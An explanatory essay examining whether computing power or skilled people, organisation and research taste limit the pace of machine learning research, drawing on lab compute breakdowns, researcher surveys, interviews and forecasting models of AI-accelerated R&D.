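# People, organisation and skills as limits on machine learning research

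## What machine learning research needs besides computing power

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples, unlike older software, which follows rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers look for better ways to train these programs, and their most expensive work is now on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which specialised chips called GPUs carry out. Researchers call this computing power *compute* and measure it in arithmetic operations, GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) or money.

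Machine learning research needs data and people as well as computing power, which is the easiest of the three to measure. People can limit research in several ways. There may be too few trained researchers and engineers, or they may judge poorly which ideas are worth testing. A company may run its teams so that good ideas wait months for chips or approval. Researchers may also test so loosely that they build on false results. How much these human limits slow progress compared with a shortage of chips is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what a research project uses from day to day.

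### One project, from the idea to the large run

Suppose a researcher wants a language model to use less computation on long texts. Part of the model, called attention, compares each word with the words before it, so the amount of computation rises steeply as the text grows. The researcher suspects that the model could perform almost as well if it skipped most of these comparisons, an approach called sparse attention.

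Forming ideas takes little time, but good judgement about which ones to test, known as research taste, is scarce. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers to describe their work. Six stressed planning and forming hypotheses, but their accounts suggested that these took far less time than putting the ideas into practice. A research scientist usually proposes an idea, and a manager decides whether the team should spend time on it. Plausible ideas often fail. For example, scientific papers look like ideal training text but can make small models worse, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it trained a small language model.

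The researcher next designs a small experiment. It needs a baseline, the existing method against which to compare the new one, which here is a proven model with ordinary attention. The researcher then trains two small models on the same data that differ only in their attention. Researchers call such a comparison an ablation, though the word strictly means removing a part to see what it contributed. The playbook advises making these tests fast, so that a team can run many, and sensitive enough to separate a real gain from noise. It also advises adopting a change only after a test has shown that it helps, and then making the improved model the new baseline. This stage uses very little compute, but a careless design can waste a lot of it later.

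Machine learning research also needs people to write and debug code. All eight of Owen's interviewees called this work time-consuming, and it remained a core part of the job for those who had become senior. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. Another singled out bugs that raise no error, where the program runs to the end but the numbers are wrong. In a large lab, a research engineer does much of this work, while infrastructure engineers look after the software that spreads training over many chips. The full report of the interviews, from the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes writing a prototype from making an established system fast, and a person good at one may be mediocre at the other.

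Owen's interviews date from 2024, before AI systems wrote much of the code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of finished research, but coding almost certainly takes up a smaller part of a project now than it did in 2024.

Running an experiment takes some human attention as well as compute, because chips fail and training can go wrong hours after it started well. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty tasks at a frontier lab (a company that trains models at or near the best available capability), has separate headings for monitoring runs and for keeping chip clusters healthy. Even experienced teams lose time to these problems. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open language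 models, the last stage of training the largest reasoning model took about five days, and the team lost at least one of them to instability.

Many training runs produce no usable results. For *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 3,534 runs behind Moshi, a speech model that the French lab Kyutai built in nine months. Kyutai had to discard 42% of the runs because of bad settings, configuration mistakes or bugs. It stopped most of these early, so they used only about a tenth of the project's compute.

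Interpreting the result also takes judgement. If the sparse model scores slightly worse, the idea may be bad, the code may contain a bug, or the difference may be chance. One of Owen's interviewees raised this problem about AI agents that report a failed experiment, but it applies equally to human researchers. Repeating the run helps but uses more compute.

If the small model does well, a manager must decide whether to pay for a larger test. Small tests mislead in both directions. An Epoch AI essay on software progress cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. One of Owen's interviewees described the reverse, training methods that had never worked on small models but work on big ones. The lab therefore needs large tests for at least part of the answer. A few decisions to scale up directed most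 of the compute in the Moshi project, where 13% of the logged runs used 89% of it and 19 runs used 30%.

### Experimental, final-training and inference compute

After many such projects, a lab combines the changes that worked and trains the model it will release. Final-training compute is used for that last step, experimental compute for trying ideas beforehand, and inference compute for running finished models, mostly to answer users. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models.

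OpenAI, like other developers, spends only a minority of its R&D compute budget on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares it with two Chinese companies that had published accounts in order to list their shares. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts GPU-hours directly for the Olmo 3 family.

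| Developer or model | Final runs as a share of research and development compute | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | money | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | money | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | money | Denain and Wu |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | GPU-hours | Morrison and colleagues |
| Moshi | under 4% | GPU-hours | López-Rauhut and colleagues |

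The company figures are rough. OpenAI's rest on documents shown to investors before the year was over and on Epoch AI's guess about how the company spread its research costs over time. The Olmo and Moshi figures are more reliable because they come from logs, although the Olmo count leaves out 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip that the team used to generate training data. Not all compute outside the final run went to testing new ideas. Of Moshi's compute, 71% went to design and tuning, almost 14% to debugging and failed runs, and 11% to ablations and safety analyses, mostly after the final model existed.

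Unfamiliar work needs more experiments. Kyutai's text model followed a standard design, and its whole development cost about 6.5 times as much as its final run. The main speech model had few precedents, and its development cost about 40 times as much as its final run. Companies that follow the leaders should therefore need less experimentation. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

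Labs now run AI agents to do research tasks, so the line between inference and research has begun to blur. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats this inference as a separate input to research. It quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the current share may still be small.

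### What a successful project adds

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose that reaching a certain test score takes 1,000 GPU-hours with ordinary attention and 250 with sparse attention. A team could use sparse attention to reach the same score in 250 GPU-hours, or use the full 1,000 to train a model that would have needed 4,000 with ordinary attention.

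Algorithmic gains multiply over several years. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. Estimates for training as a whole are higher and much less certain. The best guess in the Epoch AI essay is ten times a year, with a plausible range of two to fifty. A good part of that gain probably comes from better training data, so "algorithmic" is a little misleading.

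### What it means for an input to be the constraint

The binding constraint on research is the input whose increase would speed progress most at a given moment. High spending on an input does not prove that it is the constraint. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff, according to Epoch AI's reading of its accounts. Compute may have held the company back, or it may simply have been the input that the company could buy. Telling which is true requires knowing how much one more unit of each input would have added.

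In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's training, one group of chips had the model generate long answers, and another group used those answers to update the model. Morrison and colleagues found that generating the answers took about eight times as long as updating, so the updating chips sat idle about 75% of the time. Adding more updating chips would not have sped up the loop, but generating answers faster would have.

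People and chips are hard to compare because one engineer and one GPU are not comparable units. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. The replies would only be opinions. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer an experiment in which a lab assigns random amounts of staff and compute to its teams, but that is expensive.

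What limits a team's research also changes with time. A team that is waiting for chips in March may have them by June and be waiting for somebody to fix its code.

### One project, one lab, the whole field

People who argue about what limits research are often talking about different groups of researchers. More chips would speed up the next paper of a professor with eight GPUs, but the field as a whole may not be short of compute. The big labs may have already tested the professor's idea, and the field may need a better one. Similarly, a lab with a full data centre and unfilled engineering posts is short of engineers, but that is little evidence of what would help a university.

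Some of the Epoch AI essay's evidence on the sources of algorithmic progress comes from a study led by Hans Gundlach, whose team trained only small models and then had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. As far as the essay's author could learn from Gundlach, the team did this because it was short of compute. The extra chips it needed would have been a trivial amount for any frontier lab.

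How much headcount matters depends on whether we consider a single project or the research it builds on. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now carry out the main training of a model like Meta's Llama 3. But they would start from designs and settings that many organisations spent years refining, and the estimate does not suggest that two or three people could have worked those out.

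A lab's stock of chips is more or less fixed for months, so giving one project more GPUs leaves fewer for the others. The lab's progress then depends heavily on how its managers choose between projects. Hiring a rival's best researcher helps the lab but doesn't add to the number of researchers in the field.

### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other. They are complements when more of one is of little use without the other.

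Judgement can replace compute or make it more valuable. A researcher who can rule out nine of every ten ideas without testing them needs a tenth of the experiments. But judgement can't replace a training run when the question is whether a method still works at a hundred times the size. Good ideas and compute can raise each other's value, as Gundlach's team found when it compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At a training size of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute for the same result, and at thirty times that size it needed 26 times less.

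Much of the disagreement about what sets the pace of research is about whether people and compute are mostly substitutes or mostly complements. If they are mostly substitutes, a lab that is short of one can make up for it with more of the other. If they are mostly complements, the scarcer input limits progress, and adding more of the other soon stops helping. The same issue arises within the research cycle when AI agents do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if agents could do only some parts of the work, lacking taste for example, progress would be limited by the people who do the rest.

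## The view that computing power sets the pace

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward), made the best-known argument for the importance of compute in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that, over seventy years of artificial intelligence research, general methods that could use more computation proved most effective in the end. Researchers usually work as if they will always have the compute they have now, in which case building in what people know about a task would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But compute kept getting cheaper, and far more of it became available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

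Chess is one of Sutton's examples. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 searched enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition in which statistical methods that did much more computation beat entries with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that built-in knowledge helps at first, but later stops helping and can even hold a program back.

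Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about which methods work best over decades, while a lab has to decide what to do this year. The essay also concerns knowledge of chess or speech that people write into a program, which is different from skill at finding good general methods. Somebody had to work out how to search and learn well before the extra compute could help. So Sutton's history does not show that compute limits research more than people do. To reach that conclusion, supporters of the compute view also need to claim that researchers can find good methods only by running many experiments that use a lot of compute.

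### Why ideas need expensive tests

No theory reliably predicts whether a change to a language model will help, so researchers have to test it. If small tests always gave the right answer, a lab with good researchers would need little compute for experiments.

A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) described how a small test could mislead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers, works with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. A lab that tried it only on small models might have dropped one of the most useful methods of the past decade.

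Small tests can also pick the right method but badly understate its value, as Gundlach's team found with the transformer. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was sixfold in the team's smallest test, and the team extrapolated that it was about 91-fold at the amount of compute used to introduce the transformer in 2017. The 91-fold estimate is much less certain than the measured figures, but the trend means that the transformer would have been a good improvement, not a huge one, if the field had never moved beyond small training runs. Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress therefore happened only because compute grew.

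*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Each was used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total arithmetic used to develop it and the speed of the hardware. Among the innovations that needed a lot of compute, the requirement doubled every year.

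This supports the compute view, but Barnett also concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. Both findings can be true if only some of the listed innovations are compute-intensive. A count of innovations can't show how much the compute-intensive ones matter, because it gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major change.

### Five researchers imagine a lab with abundant labour

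If compute is the main limit, adding a huge number of workers should speed up research only modestly. Nobody can run that experiment, so for the Forethought study, Leibowich and others interviewed five researchers in March 2024 and asked them to imagine it. All five were current or former employees of leading AI companies.

In the scenario, 30 AI copies with the same skills replace each employee at the company. Each copy thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much mental labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the AI workers run on separate chips, so they don't reduce the compute available for experiments. The interviewers asked how much faster a past project would have gone, and then how long the company would need to make 3, 10 or 30 years of progress at the normal pace.

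Most of the five said the time experiments take to run would be the main limit. Faster workers can write code sooner, but they still have to wait a week for a week-long training run. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six of them spent waiting for runs. Even with infinitely fast workers it would take six weeks, so it would go only about 1.7 times as fast. In general, if waiting is a fraction *w* of a project's time and the workers can't shorten it, the project can go at most 1/*w* times as fast.

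One interviewee added that experiments were already queuing for compute. Another said that abundant workers could improve many things, including the data, the model's design and the training settings, but that testing each change would still require compute.

Their estimates varied widely:

| Researcher | Time needed in the scenario | Gain if experiments had no bugs | Gain from running experiments at smaller scale |
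|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years for 30 years of progress | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 18 months for 5 years of progress | 1.5 to 2 times | more than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 3 years for 60 years of progress | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 or 4 years for 10 years of progress | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 1 or 2 years for 10 years of progress | 5% | 15% to 20% |

The gains in the last two columns apply only to the experimental part of a project. Forethought summarises the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times normal speed. That is a small gain from 900 times the labour, as the compute view predicts, but a large gain from the same amount of compute. Progress at 20 times normal speed would require the workers to learn much more from each chip, for example by running smaller experiments or stopping hopeless ones early.

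The individual answers aren't always consistent. Researcher 5 expected only small gains from each of the four improvements the interviewers suggested: fewer bugs, better design, smaller experiments and better allocation of resources. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 1.5 times, yet the same researcher expected ten years of progress in one or two. Faster coding and new ideas might make up the difference, or the estimates may be rough guesses.

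The sample was also small and came from the interviewers' professional networks. Forethought thinks it best represents researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews are good evidence of why people inside the labs thought compute would be the main limit, but weak evidence for any particular number.

The scenario is generous to labour because it assumes that AI workers take no compute away from experiments, whereas in a real lab every copy would need chips. However, several interviewees expected the company to use its new workers to earn money, buy more compute and design better chips. This would ease the compute shortage, though more slowly than the workers could write code.

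### The shortage of chips in 2026

The interviewees were imagining a shortage, but by 2026 companies were competing hard for chips. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, cites an estimate from the consultancy SemiAnalysis that the hourly price of an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year. The H100 dates from 2022, and older chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive.

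Startups could once rent groups of chips from cloud providers without a long commitment. Providers now ask for multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% of the cost upfront, and sometimes require a guarantor. One startup backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months and could not find a suitable contract. Even Google's researchers disagree over which projects should get chips.

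Customer demand contributed to the shortage of computing power, along with research. Anthropic ran short partly because its coding product, Claude Code, was far more popular than it had expected, and the shortage contributed to frequent outages. In May 2026 it agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts of computing power from SpaceX. High prices show that chips are scarce, but some of the companies bidding for them want to serve customers. This still leaves less computing power for research, because a chip that is answering users can't also run an experiment.

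Some of the demand is also precautionary. Companies sign contracts for more capacity than they need because they can't be sure of getting it later, and a few startups that overestimated their growth have had to resell the excess. The market was tight in 2026, but the size of the orders overstates how much compute researchers could have used at once.

Labs have nonetheless rapidly increased their spending on compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

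Earlier in the decade, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, expected growth in compute to slow because training was expensive, chips were scarce and very large models were hard to spread over many processors. It advised governments to put more weight on attracting and training researchers than on outspending rivals. CSET was right to expect scarce chips and greater gains from better algorithms, but it did not foresee that companies would keep spending so much more on compute while the algorithms improved.

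### Better algorithms, found with more compute

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, which seems at first to contradict the compute view. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Anthropic clarified that this includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

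Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, with a capability score that combines many tests. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 also scored far above GPT-4o, which had about the same loss, and that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

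But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because the first is about compute for final training runs and the second is about compute for experiments.

Suppose a lab uses 10 units of compute to train this year's model and another 10 to train next year's. In between, it uses 90 units on experiments and finds better methods, which make next year's model much better. Because the two final training runs are the same size, anyone comparing the models would attribute the whole improvement to algorithms. But the lab might not have found those methods without the 90 units. OpenAI's spending in 2024 looked roughly like this.

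So cheap final runs are consistent with the compute view but don't prove it. The lab in the example also needed people to design the experiments, and Kaplan's two statements don't show whether more compute would have helped it more than better researchers would have.

The same distinction comes up in a dispute over why Anthropic has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

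Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that training compute is the wrong quantity to rule out. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. After counting that compute, Tadepalli attributes under half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic increased its experimental compute as a sensible company would, without measuring the actual increase.

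METR's findings also include one that counts against the compute view. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. This is hard to assess from outside because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A company whose spending on compute quadruples every year might also see no bottleneck because it keeps buying enough compute to avoid one.

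Some policy proposals already rely on the importance of experimental compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that auditors check how AI companies use their chips and that companies move compute from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping the share of compute used to improve capabilities at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. This estimate assumes that experiments set the pace, so it can't be evidence that they do. Barnett's catalogue gives some reason to expect a smaller effect, at least for pretraining methods that took little compute to develop.

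### What a queue of experiments proves

The interviewee who mentioned a backlog of experiments took it as a sign that compute was the limit. A critic can reply that the backlog only shows that researchers have uses for more compute, and that the waiting experiments may not be worth running. If researchers don't pay for GPU time from their own budgets, a queue will form even when their ideas are poor, and choosing experiments better might help as much as adding chips.

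Supporters of the compute view can answer that it is hard to choose experiments much better without running them. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that competent researchers already choose well, that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do, and that past experiments are little help in deciding where to go next. Avoiding obvious mistakes may not free much compute either. In Kyutai's speech project, the many discarded runs used only about a tenth of the compute.

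Another interviewee thought that a few experiments are probably worth far more than the rest, in which case choosing well matters a great deal. Suppose a lab has 100 experiments waiting, can run ten a month, and only five of the 100 will produce anything useful. If it picks at random, it will find one useful result every two months on average. With perfect judgement, it would find all five in the first month using half its capacity. After that, more compute would not help until the lab had more good ideas to test.

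Real judgement falls somewhere between those extremes, so we can't tell from the queue alone which input is scarce. The compute view is strongest if judgement is hard to improve and the open questions need large runs. It is weaker for work that needs few chips. One interviewee said that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, uses only a small fraction of compute and is limited more by talent.

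## The view that skilled people set the pace

Some researchers and forecasters think that talent limits much of machine learning research, not just fine-tuning. They argue that two labs with the same chips can progress at very different speeds if one chooses better experiments, finds its bugs sooner and interprets the results correctly. They may mean that the field has too few trained people, or that the best researchers achieve far more than competent ones. Training more graduates would do much more to fix a shortage of people than a shortage of good judgement.

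### What American researchers reported in 2022

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 CSET survey that asked AI researchers in the United States what held back their own projects. The team collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in one of 20 leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at a US institution. It added 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry, found through LinkedIn. From this pool of about 31,000 it received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

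Each respondent picked the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, and rated how important various factors were to its success. Of the respondents, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

Respondents can call everything important, so asking how they would spend money is more revealing. If the budget of their current or latest project doubled, 52% would first hire people, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data. The 52% includes both respondents who wanted researchers and those who wanted programmers or engineers, so it doesn't only reflect demand for better ideas. Some of the demand for programmers has probably disappeared now that AI systems write much of the code.

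The team also asked how often a shortage had changed respondents' plans over the previous two years. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Many seem to have dealt with compute shortages by shrinking or changing projects rather than cancelling them.

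Even the 43% figure may understate how much compute mattered. One respondent wanted more compute but chose projects that didn't depend on it, and added that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". Researchers who adapt like this will rarely reject a project for lack of compute, because they don't consider projects that need a lot of it.

The table shows the share of respondents who strongly agreed that each factor had mattered to AI progress in the past decade or would matter in the next.

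| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. The row on researchers is evidence against the view that the field mainly needs more people. Respondents overwhelmingly valued expertise on their own projects, but only about a third strongly agreed that a larger field would drive progress. They seem to have thought that skill mattered more than the number of researchers.

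Academics and people in industry gave similar answers. Academics spent less money on their most compute-intensive project, and many used university machines that were already paid for, but they reported about as many GPU-hours. They may still have had less computing power, because their chips may have been older or slower. Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, yet they were not significantly more worried about the next decade. Most academics did not name compute as a major reason to leave for industry.

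The amount of compute people already used made more difference. Heavier users worried more about having enough in future, changed their plans more often for lack of it and were more likely to make it their first priority for a larger budget. Academics who used the most compute were the most worried. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who like compute-intensive work may have chosen compute-intensive fields. Frontier labs use far more compute than almost any respondent, so the survey's overall averages are a poor guide to what limits those labs.

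The survey has other weaknesses. If everyone in the pool was invited, only about 1.3% completed it, and they may differ from those who didn't. Respondents judged their own projects, and people readily credit their own successes to skill. The industry sample came from engineering job titles and 46 startups, so few respondents had probably trained the largest models. The main round took place in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and companies began to spend much more on language models.

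The respondents' wishes were not entirely consistent either. Asked what the government should provide, 325 chose grants, 268 chose compute and only 148 chose technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people preferred resources they could use flexibly, and may not have wanted staff they had not picked.

Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was holding back work on large general-purpose models, but they reasonably think this affected a small minority of researchers. Their survey is good evidence that most American AI researchers in 2022 needed skilled colleagues more than chips, but weak evidence about the few companies that now do the most expensive work.

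### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, argued in November 2025 that ideas were becoming scarce at the frontier too, and that there were already more companies than ideas. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research. Companies had liked scaling because larger models trained on more data reliably improved, which made it a low-risk way to spend money. But the supply of text for pretraining is finite, and Sutskever doubted that making everything a hundred times larger would transform the results. He said labs would have to look for new methods again.

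Sutskever also argued that researchers don't need the largest computers to show that an idea works. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed two GPUs, and the inventors of the transformer used no more than 64 for any experiment. In the 1990s, by contrast, people with good ideas often couldn't demonstrate them because their computers were too small.

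The transformer supports Sutskever's view, because 64 chips were enough to show its large advantage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits his view less well, because it may not help very small models.

Sutskever accepted that a company trying to build the best system benefits from more compute, especially if its rivals use the same methods. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has much less compute than OpenAI or Google, which gives him a commercial reason to emphasise ideas. Events in 2026 partly supported the forecast. Kaplan credited better algorithms with most of the recent gains, but Anthropic's spending on compute kept rising quickly. An age of research may need as much compute as an age of scaling, with more of it going to experiments.

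### Research taste as a multiplier

If good ideas are scarce, progress depends on how well researchers find and recognise them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a set of equations for forecasting AI progress, includes a number for this skill. The project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, defines research taste as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its central equation is:

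research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work a lab can do, depends on coding labour and experimental compute, which the project treats as slight complements. The project then multiplies throughput by taste, so a lab with twice the taste gets twice the research effort from the same programmers and chips.

Suppose two teams test new ideas at large scale and every test needs the same number of chips. One team's ideas survive the test 6% of the time, and the other's 2%. With enough chips for 100 tests, the better team finds six improvements and the weaker team two. The weaker team would need 300 tests, and three times the chips, to find six. This assumes that the improvements are equally valuable and that the weaker team has 300 ideas to try.

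The weaker team would need even more chips under the AI Futures Project's equations, which assume that compute has diminishing returns. Throughput grows at most in proportion to compute to the power of 0.65, so tripling the chips would at most about double the throughput, since 3<sup>0.65</sup> is about 2.0. To triple the throughput, the team would need at least 3<sup>1/0.65</sup>, or about 5.4, times the chips. Diminishing returns are plausible because a team that runs 300 tests side by side can't use the first hundred results to choose the next hundred tests.

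A high success rate isn't always a sign of good taste. A team that tries only small, safe adjustments will succeed often but gain little, while an ambitious team may fail nine times and then find something important. The gains from a better success rate are also limited, since a team whose ideas already succeed half the time can at most double that rate.

Faster workers still have to wait for training runs, which limits how much they can speed up research. Better taste in choosing experiments avoids this limit because each experiment teaches the team more. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) make this point in *Takeoff Forecast* against the argument that the slowest step in research must cap its speed. If researchers can choose experiments that are several times as valuable, progress speeds up by the same factor, even if every other step takes as long as before.

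The argument works only if much more valuable experiments exist and somebody can recognise them before running them. If competent researchers already choose experiments well, as one interviewee told Forethought, the gain would be much smaller.

Taste still matters when experiments are short. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and by 2026 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. The estimate is very uncertain, and the speedrun is tiny by frontier-lab standards. Still, it shows that people can spend days looking for a small improvement even when a training run takes minutes.

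### How much the best researchers add

To estimate how much researchers differ, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project questioned friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering, it was 3.25 times.

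A real company wouldn't gain this much, because some of its staff are already at the top level. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that raising everyone to that level would bring half of the 6.25-fold gain in multiplicative terms, which is 2.5-fold because 2.5 times 2.5 is 6.25.

They also reported two informal polls about compute. These appear below beside the answers about skill.

| Change | Median estimate of research speed | Who answered |
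|---|---|---|
| Everyone as good as the best, instead of the median | 6.25 times | 8 current or former lab staff |
| The same, for research taste alone | 3.25 times | 8 current or former lab staff |
| Ten times the compute | between 1.2 and 2 times | 185 Twitter users |
| Ten times the compute | 1.18 times | 6 AI safety researchers |
| A tenth of the compute | 0.6 times | 6 AI safety researchers |

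Better people seem to be worth far more than ten times the chips, but this comparison may overstate the gap, because the people who answered the compute questions probably used less compute than researchers at frontier labs do. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted for this by guessing that frontier researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their current speed, rather than 60%.

The questions also differ in scope, since the compute polls asked people about their own research and the skill question was about a whole company. A company with ten times the chips may gain more than a single researcher would, because it can start projects that it would otherwise have turned down, while the researcher has no more hours to think of experiments. The eight lab staff were friends of the forecasters, and they were imagining a company that none of them had seen.

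Kokotajlo and Lifland also guess that if a company gave its most valuable team all of its compute instead of a fifth, the team would go only about 1.5 times as fast. The team would still have to write code between experiments, and its chips would do little of value in the meantime. For a team in 2024, this supports the view that skilled people set the pace, but faster coding should weaken the effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a team with superhuman AI programmers to go almost five times as fast with five times the compute.

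The AI Futures Project used a similar gap in its later model, where a researcher better than 99.9% of the others in a lab has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. The lab's overall taste is the average of its researchers' taste, so replacing one median researcher in a lab of 1,000 with someone at that level raises it by only about a quarter of one percent.

That seems far too low if the new arrival chooses the direction for hundreds of colleagues. A plain average suits a lab where everyone controls an equal share of the experiments. If a few people decide how to spend most of the compute, their taste matters much more than everyone else's, and one poor decision can waste months of competent work. The project's estimate of the gap between researchers is also uncertain because, by its own account, only some of the model's numbers rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

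The gap may be wider when researchers outside the big companies are included. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that the median researcher at a frontier lab has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. If so, the same chips would produce much more research at a frontier lab than in most other places. The difference in taste may exist partly because frontier labs hire well, and partly because their researchers see so many more experiments.

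### How researchers gain and lose taste

Oliver Sourbut's 2025 essay *You can't skip exploration* explains why seeing more experiments matters. It describes taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be informative. Taste includes thinking of promising experiments and telling good proposals from bad ones, and a researcher can be much better at one than the other.

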